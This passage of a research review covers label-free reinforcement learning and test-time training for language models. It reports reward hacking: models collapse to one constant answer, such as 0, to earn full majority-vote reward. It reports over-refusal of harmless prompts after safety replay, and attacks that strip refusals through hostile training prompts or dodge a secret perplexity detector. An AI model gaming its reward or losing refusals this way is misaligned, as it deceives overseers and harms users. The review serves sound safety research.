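| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmless instructions | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
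| Llama-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

*Accuracy on AMC problems in per cent, from Khattar and colleagues.*

The two Qwen models still improved on their starting scores. Llama-3B ended below its starting score with every mixture, and Llama-8B solved no problems after training with the Llama Artifacts.

Khattar and colleagues call this loss a reasoning tax. They lengthened the mixed runs from 250 to 350 steps to keep the amount of mathematics training about the same. If the program drew prompts evenly, 350 steps would supply about 1,750 mathematics prompts, compared with 2,000 in the unmixed runs. The shortfall might explain some of the smallest losses, but not Llama-3B's drop from 31.5 to 18.1 per cent.

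The training logs show that models began to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem. After training with WildJailbreak, Llama-1B often declared that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0. This makes the apparent improvement in refusals harder to interpret, because a judge that looks for harmful content will also count a useless response as safe. A low attack success rate in a model that scores 1.2 per cent in mathematics may therefore partly reflect broken output. However, Llama-8B still fulfilled 88 per cent of the harmful requests after it had lost all its ability on AMC problems.

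### A filter that checks only for a number

One precaution is to let the model learn only from mathematics. Khattar and colleagues tried rewarding the model only when the majority answer was a number. With Qwen-0.5B and a stream that simply mixed in JailbreakV-28k prompts, this eliminated both the change in refusals and the loss in mathematics performance.

However, an adversary can write prompts that tie the reward to compliance with a harmful request. The filter failed against such prompts in both Qwen models because it checks only the form of the final answer. A better filter would have to judge the whole response for harm, which would require a separate safety model whose mistakes would affect the training.

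Two features of the experiments limit how far the results extend. Khattar and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, so only the reward and the small learning rate restrained the updates. Their largest model had eight billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. A larger model with more firmly established refusals might change less, though a stream of millions of prompts might change it more.

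### When agreement replaces accuracy

The reward is highest when all responses agree, and the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer to every problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on about 17,000 competition problems. Its accuracy on other tests initially rose as fast as it did when the model was trained on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This happened even though the training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

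*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also calculated a wheel's maximum speed correctly, then answered 0. Because all its responses gave 0 as the final answer, each earned the full reward.

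He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a paper that shares its second author with the original method, analysed why this happens. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's latest version. If training on that answer continued until it had nothing more to gain, the new probability would be

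p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Each real update makes only part of this change, but p keeps approaching 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. A stronger penalty slows the process, but p still approaches 1 because the penalty is measured against the latest version of the model, which also keeps changing.

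Five rewards that depend only on the model's own output, including majority votes and several measures of confidence, all improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy at first and then reduced it, though in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short responses, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Even the most stable settings found for majority voting ended in collapse after about 1,000 steps. Training the model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward changed its answer from right to wrong or the reverse on only three. On the other 22, the model only became surer of its original answer.

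#### Why small tests looked safe

Whether a model learns to exploit the reward depends heavily on how many different questions it trains on. In He and colleagues' runs of 600 steps, models that trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while models that trained on 512 or more learned to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest an explanation. With only 30 questions, a model soon settles on one answer to each. All its responses to a question then earn the same reward, so none is above average and the weights stop changing. With a large collection, the model keeps encountering questions to which it gives inconsistent answers, until giving the same answer to every question becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

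He and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small, specialised sets of questions. They even found that training on 32 problems improved results on other tests, although almost every majority answer was wrong. But a public service constantly receives new prompts, which makes it more like the large collection. As with the image classifiers, a short test on a small benchmark could miss the collapse.

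#### Damage that averages hide

Accuracy can also fall on particular questions while the average rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Overall, accuracy fell on 21.6 per cent of problems, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. Most of the average gain came from problems that the model already solved some of the time and came to solve more reliably. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on 53.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, yet its average score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. Stronger models lost accuracy on far fewer problems. For Qwen3-4B, the figure was only 0.8 per cent of the same set.

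Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found the same on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to a different answer. If two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few samples can determine which one wins. In a simulation with eight samples per vote, the answer that started in second place won 30 per cent of the time.

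Taking more votes removes some of this luck but can't correct a model that is usually wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If each response has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of five responses is right about 32 per cent of the time, and a vote of 65 about 5 per cent.

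### Fixes, and what they leave unchecked

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on several tests, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the collection, was enough to show when to stop. They also kept the original model's pseudo-labels fixed, which gave similar accuracy without the collapse because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse.

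Lin and colleagues instead track how often the majority answer to each problem changes. If it changes often and then suddenly stops, a wrong answer may have just become the majority. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives small rewards to popular minority answers, and skips many updates once a disputed answer has settled. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score over four tests from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent and cut the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. Other methods set stricter tests for agreement. *Co-rewarding* (2025) looks for agreement across rephrased versions of a question, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when the consensus is strong. All of these methods still base rewards on the model's own answers, a limitation that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)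 points out for such safeguards in general.

An outside check, where available, removes that limitation. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof check determines whether it earns a reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to catch popular but false answers. Both methods suit mathematics, where a program can test a result, but no comparable program can determine whether a model should refuse a request.

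*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) trains a model on open-ended requests by rewarding responses to which a separate model assigns a high probability. The model in training can't earn this reward just by agreeing with itself, but its refusals would depend on the separate model. If the separate model assigned a higher probability to harmful compliance than to a refusal, training would reward compliance.

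## Language models that train on the prompt before answering

In the simplest form of test-time training, the system trains a copy of the model to predict the text of the prompt a user has just sent, answers with that copy and then discards it. This takes only a few steps on one prompt, while training by majority vote takes hundreds of steps on many questions.

### The same loss as pre-training

For a prompt made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the copy takes gradient steps on

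L(θ) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token after processing the ones before it. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and if a training step raises the probability to 0.05, the token adds only 3.0. Nobody has to label anything, because the prompt already contains the next token. But the loss covers only the prompt, so it doesn't measure the quality of the answer that follows or whether the model should give one.

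Another version trains the copy on worked examples related to the question. In both versions, many systems leave the original weights alone and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside each large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + sBA

The multiplier s is fixed. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 16 together hold about 131,000. Dropping A and B restores the original model.

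### Gains on long documents and puzzles

Training on text that the model can already read may seem redundant. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, explain why it can help with long documents. To produce each word, a language model divides its attention among all the earlier tokens according to a score for each. If m irrelevant tokens score within Δ of the one that matters, the share of attention that token receives is at most

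1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 2 and 1,000 such distractors, the share is at most 0.7 per cent, and with 10,000 it is at most 0.07 per cent. Having the model write out more reasoning doesn't solve this, because the same weights compute the scores, but a gradient step can raise the score of the relevant token.

One method processes the document once and stores the result. It then trains only the weights that produce the model's attention queries, which are compared with the stored representation of the document, and leaves that representation unchanged. This saves a lot of computation, because one training step for the whole model on 100,000 tokens takes about as much as generating 120,000 tokens. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method raised average scores on parts of two long-document tests by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

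Gains were smaller in later experiments. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning version of the same model on passages from each document in LongBench-v2, one of those tests. Training on random passages lowered its accuracy from 40.4 to 38.9 per cent, while training on passages chosen by a stronger model that could see the correct answer raised it to 45.9. The correct answer isn't available in practice, so Zhu and colleagues have the model choose the relevant passages itself. Accuracy then rose from 30.7 to 35.3 per cent on documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but only from 46.7 to 47.7 on shorter ones. In the same comparison, Bansal and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the longer documents and slightly lowered it on the shorter ones. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports gains on LongBench-v2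 of 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models that depend on this kind of learning. Their system processes a text in blocks of about 1,000 tokens and takes a gradient step after each one, so the weights store what the model can no longer attend to directly. At 128,000 tokens, a model with three billion weights ran 2.7 times faster than one with ordinary attention and predicted text slightly better. The system also trains on its own output after generating each full block.

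The best-known results on hard reasoning come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model can train on those pairs before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls test-time training the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent on the harder second version, using a model of four billion weights at $0.20 per puzzle.

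### Training on a plain harmful request

Antonelli and colleagues tested how this training affects refusals when nobody tries to exploit it. For each of 50 harmful requests, they trained each model on the text of the request alone, sampled ten answers to it, and then restored the weights. They gave the models no harmful answers to learn from and no wording designed to get past refusals.

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
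|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

*Share of 50 harmful requests, in per cent, that the model fulfilled in at least one of ten attempts after training with LoRA, from Antonelli and colleagues. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.*

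Antonelli and colleagues summarise these results as an average rise from 4 to 17 per cent. For a single attempt, the average rose from about 1 to 8 per cent. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which they did only for the five smaller models, the ten-attempt average rose from 4 to 20 per cent. This also weakened Gemma 7B, which LoRA had not, raising its rate from 10 to 18 per cent. Hostile training examples removed most refusals, measured over ten attempts, even in the largest models.

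### How solid is the rise from 4 to 17 per cent?

The 17 per cent figure averages each model's worst safety result, regardless of how many steps produced it. It combines results from Qwen2.5 7B after one step, Llama3 8B after two and Llama3 70B after ten. A provider would normally choose one setting for each model in advance, without knowing which was worst. Averages at a fixed number of steps are lower.

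| Set of requests | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Worst step for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (50) | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 4.7 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Weapons and drugs (48) | 30.4 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 29.5 | 26.2 | 52.1 |

*Ten-attempt success in per cent, averaged over the seven models with LoRA. The averages at fixed steps are calculated from Antonelli and colleagues' results for each model.*

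Picking the worst of four results can also make chance variation look like an effect. If a model's true rate stayed at 4 per cent and each run were an independent draw of 50 requests, the highest of four runs would average about 7 per cent. Each request counts for two percentage points, so Llama3 70B's rise from 4 to 8 per cent is only two extra requests. Chance could easily explain that rise, but not Qwen2.5 7B's rise from one request to 19. The increase after one step also appears on the two other sets, although JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from the same collection as the main set.

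It is harder to explain why the effect fades with more steps. Antonelli and colleagues used different settings for each number of steps, with smaller learning rates for longer runs, so the table doesn't show one model recovering its refusals as training continues. They also chose the settings using one of their attacks, so the settings may be unusually damaging to refusals or ill-suited to training on a plain prompt.

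Those settings are more aggressive than those of at least one method designed to be useful. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) applies LoRA to two kinds of weight matrix, with a multiplier s of 2 under the usual formula. For the single step that most weakened Qwen2.5 7B, Antonelli and colleagues trained every kind of linear layer with a multiplier of 64, so the same values in A and B would change the weights 32 times as much. Their prompts were also single short requests, with no buried passage for training to bring out. Nobody would train on such prompts to improve answers, but a service that trained on every prompt would include them. A harmful question at the end of a long document would be a more realistic test.

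Alignment seems to survive better in larger models. The two largest barely changed on the main set or on JailbreakBench, but Antonelli and colleagues took the settings for both from smaller models instead of tuning them. Qwen3 32B changed more on the requests about weapons and drugs, where its rate rose from 5 of 48 requests to 12 after five steps.

Antonelli and colleagues also ran the plain-request test through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fulfilled any of the requests after five or ten steps. The Qwen3 8B result is close to the local one, where only one request in 50 succeeded at those lengths. The service did not let them set the LoRA multiplier. These results are reassuring about the settings tested, but the local effect in Qwen3 8B was largest after a single step.

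Refusals of harmless requests did not change consistently. Llama3 8B's refusal rate on them fell from 30 to 10 per cent after two steps. It began fulfilling more harmful requests at the same point, which suggests that it had become more willing to answer in general. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.4 to 6.8 per cent after one step, while it also fulfilled many more harmful ones. The training seems to have made it worse at telling the two apart.

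### Empty answers that judges count as harmful

The broken output that Antonelli and colleagues had to discount often begins by agreeing to the request, so automated judges mistake it for a harmful answer. An overtrained model may open with "Sure, here is a list" and then either restate the request and stop or repeat the same phrase hundreds of times.

To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers from their own experiments to 300 human-labelled ones. The standard judge, Llama3 70B, classified all 50 as harmful, which lowered its accuracy from 91.0 to 78.0 per cent. The size of the drop depends on the share of broken answers, which was one in seven in this test, so the error in a real experiment could be smaller or larger.

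Broken answers count as safe, so they have to be identified first. Simple rules that look for repetition and copied prompts caught 45 of the 50 broken answers. A language model asked to judge validity caught all 50, but it also rejected some real answers because the benchmark had cut them off at 150 tokens. When it was instructed to ignore the cutoff, overall accuracy reached 92.3 per cent. On the original 300 answers, accuracy was still 91.0 per cent because the correction did not fix the judge's other mistakes, including 21 safe answers that it labelled harmful.

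The attack success rates in the tables include this correction, so some of the apparent improvement after ten steps could come from broken output instead of refusals.

### Why a few steps can be enough

Antonelli and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales gradients. When AdamW trains all the weights directly, its first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient was. The amount of text therefore hardly affects how far the model moves, and whether a single short prompt affects refusals depends on how sensitive they are to such a move.

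Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusals are easily disrupted because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They compared the probabilities that chat models and their versions from before safety training gave to each token of harmful answers. These differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", because it usually continued the refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theory of how safety training could come to change the opening and leave the rest to the model's tendency to continue as it began.

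The arithmetic shows how fragile this makes a refusal. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Suppose the continuation has a probability of 0.9 given the opening, and safety training has pushed the opening's probability down to 0.001. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is then about 1 per cent. If an update raises the opening's probability to 0.05, which is still low, that chance rises to 37 per cent.

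Qi and colleagues found some causal support for this in ordinary fine-tuning. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, it fulfilled 23.4 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1.5 per cent. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of its answers during training, it fulfilled 3.2 per cent.

More recent work suggests that models can come to refuse fewer harmful requests without losing the ability to recognise harm. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 variants. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. They measured the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers fitted to the original models and then left unchanged. At the last word of the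 request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every variant. Just before the answer began, the separation shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in the variants with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the rest. Most of this loss happened within the first 25 of 200 training steps. Probes show what information a model's activity contains but not whether the model uses it, so these results don't prove that the weaker signal caused the weaker refusals.

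Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7 per cent in models that had started near zero. Starting the answer with a refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without further changes to the weights. In the last layer, fine-tuning also made the probability of a refusal 11.2 times more sensitive to small weight changes, while sensitivity on a science quiz grew only 1.2 times. Safety also depends on which weights change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, whereas altering a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

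All this evidence comes from fine-tuning on at least dozens of examples that included answers. Training on a plain prompt never shows the model an answer, so it doesn't directly train the opening words. It may weaken refusals indirectly, through weights that the prompt and the answer share, but none of these studies tested that. The location of the damage suggests comparing two methods next. Tandon and colleagues' system updates layers of the type that Guo and colleagues found to be sensitive, in the last quarter of the network, while Bansal and colleagues' method doesn't update those layers.

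### Measuring the model's surprise at harmful answers

A provider can check a changed copy before letting it answer. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The provider keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions qᵢ, each with the opening of a harmful answer tᵢ, and calculates how far the perplexity of each opening fell during training:

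Dᵢ = perplexity before(tᵢ | qᵢ) − perplexity after(tᵢ | qᵢ)

d = mean of D / standard deviation of D

The provider flags a request if d, the average fall in perplexity divided by its standard deviation, exceeds a threshold. The provider has to calibrate this threshold separately for each model. For example, if perplexity falls by 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.8. The provider would flag that request on Llama3 8B, where the threshold is 0.56, but not on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it is 0.91.

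In tests on four models, the detector flagged every hostile request and at most 2 per cent of harmless ones. The samples were small, with 49 hostile and 50 harmless requests per model, so 2 per cent is a single false alarm. A detector that missed 6 per cent of attacks on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 49. A false alarm rate of 2 per cent would also produce 20,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily.

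Secrecy matters because the detector checks only those 100 answers. An attacker who knew them could keep the model unlikely to give those answers while making it more likely to give others. Antonelli and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test such an attack. They took their answers from JailbreakBench, which is public, so a provider would have to write a new set and keep it secret.

All the detector's tests involved training on examples that a user had supplied, so it is unknown whether it would detect the smaller, accidental weakening from training on a plain prompt. Cao and colleagues found that a probe fitted to the original model still identifies harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that a provider could also use a probe to screen requests in the plain-prompt case, even when the model no longer refuses them reliably.

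### Does discarding the weights contain the damage?

When test-time training changes a model's weights for only one request, errors don't build up over a stream of inputs, and one user's prompt doesn't alter another user's answers. Antonelli and colleagues restored the weights after every request, so all the harmful answers they counted occurred despite this protection.

The protection also depends on how many training steps the model takes before the reset. The longest runs in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments took ten steps. Tandon and colleagues' system takes about 128 steps while processing 128,000 tokens, and more as it writes. If an assistant built this way kept one set of changing weights through a long working session, updates could accumulate for days before the reset.

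Discarding the copy also makes incidents harder to investigate, because nobody can examine the model that gave the harmful answer unless the provider has saved its LoRA matrices, or the prompt and every training setting needed to recreate it.

Returning to the same weights for every request is a large advantage for testing, because a developer can turn the training on before release and measure refusals under the conditions users will meet. In a standard test of Qwen2.5 7B with frozen weights, 2 per cent of harmful requests would have succeeded within ten attempts, but after one training step the rate was 38 per cent. The developer would also have to test the exact settings it planned to use, since the rate after five steps was only 4 per cent.

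## Updates designed to keep or restore safe behaviour

Updates can also be designed to make a model safer. A frozen model that answers a harmful request will probably do so again. An update could correct the harmful answer before the user sees it, or restore refusals that the model lost through other training. Researchers have built methods for both purposes, but have tested most of them only on single requests or a few updates.

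### Adjusting the prompt until the answer scores as safe

A language model represents each token of a prompt as an embedding of a thousand or more numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust these numbers for one prompt at a time, without changing the model's weights.

The safety signal comes from OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. If the highest score for the model's answer is 0.1 or more, the method looks for nearby embeddings that lead to a safer answer. The service doesn't supply a gradient, so the method estimates one by adding random noise to the embeddings and scoring the new answers:

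g = average of U × [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ

Here X stands for the embeddings, U for the noise, μ for its scale and Φ for the highest harm score. Suppose an answer scores 0.60, and raising one number in the embeddings by 0.05 lowers the score to 0.50. The estimated slope is −0.10/0.05 = −2, so the method raises that number. It stops when the score falls below 0.1, or after ten steps. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each embedding is still the original.

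Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with between one and 20 billion weights on 2,000 harmful prompts written to get past refusals. Before the adjustment, the service flagged between 17 and 278 answers per model. Afterwards, it flagged none from four of the models and 59 from the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, down from 278. Three earlier defences reduced the number of flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B less, from 218 to between 85 and 199. The adjustment took between 12 and 28 seconds per prompt on average.

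The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same service guides the search and grades the result. An unsafe answer that the service wrongly scored as safe would count as a success. A provider with access to the same scores could also simply withhold any answer that scored above 0.1. Adjusting the embeddings might help the user more than withholding the answer, but Saglam and Kalogerias did not compare the two.

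They also tested 210 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and the average harm scores did not rise. Refusals usually score low too, so this doesn't show that the models still answered the prompts. Most of these prompts probably went through unchanged, since the typical first answer scored far below 0.1.

Nothing carries over to the next prompt, so errors can't accumulate. But the method relies on the model's existing refusals. Saglam and Kalogerias describe it as amplifying existing alignment and attribute the failures in Gemma partly to limited safety training. The method may therefore work worst on a model whose refusals have already weakened, a case they did not test.

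### Updating an adapter when a story turns toxic

In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) present CAP-TTA, a method that aims to reduce bias in stories by updating only the weights of a small LoRA adapter. They found that Qwen3-4B's stories were more biased when it was given toxic prompts, which differed sharply from ordinary writing prompts. However, CAP-TTA triggers an update based on the toxicity of what the model has just written, not on whether the prompt is unfamiliar.

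The model writes a story in four segments of 128 tokens. Three classifiers score each segment for toxicity, and if their average exceeds 0.3, the adapter takes ten gradient steps on a small batch of harmless text before the story continues. Each adapter weight φ changes by the rule

new φ = φ − αg / (F + λ)

where g is the gradient, α the learning rate and λ a small constant. F is the weight's Fisher information, which Shen and colleagues compute in advance. EATA uses the same quantity to penalise movement in image classifiers, whereas CAP-TTA uses it to shorten the steps of sensitive weights. With λ = 0.01, the same gradient moves a weight with F = 0.09 ten times as far as one with F = 0.99.

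The advance calculation makes the updates fast. Each took 0.84 seconds, compared with 5.3 for AdamW. About a quarter of segments triggered an update, and test time still rose from 6.6 to about 9.8 seconds.

The reduction in bias was very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, three other classifiers gave Qwen3-4B's stories an average bias score of 0.452 without updates and 0.443 with them. A second setting, which updated after 78 per cent of segments, reached 0.437. Lowering the trigger to 0.25 (0.469) or replacing the update rule with AdamW (0.468) gave worse scores than no updates. Human annotators judged two of 20 stories biased with CAP-TTA and three of 20 without it.

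Shen and colleagues reset the adapter at the start of each session, so their results don't cover a long stream. They did not measure refusals of harmful or harmless requests. The signal comes from fixed classifiers and a fixed bank of harmless text, both of which would eventually need replacing because, as Shen and colleagues argue, what counts as biased changes over time and between cultures.

### Adding the tuning back after retraining

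Further pre-training on new text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes restoring it by arithmetic. The developer subtracts the weights of the base model, which has only had pre-training, from those of the instruction-tuned model. The difference is the instruction residual, and the developer adds it to the base model after retraining:

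restored = retrained base + (tuned − original base)

For a weight that was 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 after tuning, the residual is 0.12. If retraining moves the base weight to 0.55, the restored weight is 0.67.

Adding the retraining effect of 0.05 to the tuned weight of 0.62 gives the same answer. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling* (2026) uses this second form: it trains an adapter on the base model, then attaches it to the tuned one. It cites earlier work explaining that such transfers can succeed because the base and tuned models have very similar weights.

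Adding the residual should fail when retraining changes what the residual does. Suppose a model refuses a request when the product of two weights, a and b, exceeds 1.4. Both weights are 1 in the base model. Tuning adds a residual of 0.5 to a, which raises the product to 1.5, so the model refuses. If retraining the base model lowers b to 0.6, adding the same residual raises the product to only 0.9, and the model complies. The risk grows as retraining moves the weights further. It is greatest between unrelated models, where weights in the same position can have different roles, and the workshop paper proposes transfers only within a model family.

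An earlier paper on the method, *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that restored Llama 3 models scored an average of 4 points higher than the instruction-tuned models they were compared with after 500 million tokens of new text, and 5 points higher after a billion. The scores measure how well the models follow instructions and perform tasks. Refusals might return too, since they largely come from the same tuning, but the scores don't show whether they do, or whether the restored models would refuse more harmless requests.

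A developer can also add only part of the residual. Adding half would bring the example weight to 0.61. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) studies models between the base and tuned versions, in steps of one eighth. But adding half the residual doesn't necessarily preserve half the refusals, so the developer would need to test safety at each strength.

The safety signal here comes from the developer's original tuning, so it can go out of date. The residual may no longer fit a base model that has changed repeatedly. It will also restore the developer's old policy, even if the developer now wants the model to refuse something new.

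### Penalising divergence from a reference model

Instead of repairing a model afterwards, a developer can try to hold its behaviour steady during training. One way is to penalise answers that diverge from those of a reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over possible outputs y, with p₀ as the reference model's probabilities and p as those of the model in training. The training loss becomes

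L = task loss + γ × average KL on safety prompts

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike EATA's Fisher penalty, this one lets the weights move as long as the outputs stay similar.

In a simple case, a model can only refuse or comply. If the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and the updated model with probability 0.70, the divergence is about 0.20. If the updated model's refusal probability falls to 0.20, the divergence rises to about 1.34, so the penalty is much larger for a collapse in refusals than for a modest decline.

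The choice of reference matters when a model is updated repeatedly. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the model as it stood just before the latest round of training. Suppose the probability of refusal starts at 0.95 and each round lowers it by two percentage points. The divergence in each round is at most 0.004, but after ten rounds the probability is 0.75 and the divergence from the original model is 0.14. Updating the reference each round therefore permits slow drift, but keeping it fixed also resists later changes that the developer wants.

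### Matching the old model or replaying refusals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested a closely related penalty with a fixed reference. They trained two chat models on three tasks in succession (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), using 5,000 examples per task. They added 500 safety examples to this data, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a helpful answer with a harmless request that resembled an attack.

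In replay, the model trained to produce the supplied answers to the safety examples. In matching, it trained to give the same logits as the original chat model on those examples, measuring the gap by squared differences instead of KL divergence.

| Model and training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
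| Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| With matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| With replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| With both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| With matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| With replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| With both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

*Results in per cent after three tasks, averaged over three task orders, from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Both tests of harmless requests use prompts that resemble harmful ones.*

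Matching kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Llama still did well on harmful requests, but it also still refused most of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. The original Mistral fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests, and a model trained to match it fulfilled nearly as many.

Replay was much more effective against harmful requests, but both models then refused about a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. Task scores were similar under every method, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have missed this. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in replay lowered Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard prompts by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two task orders tested, but raised its attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

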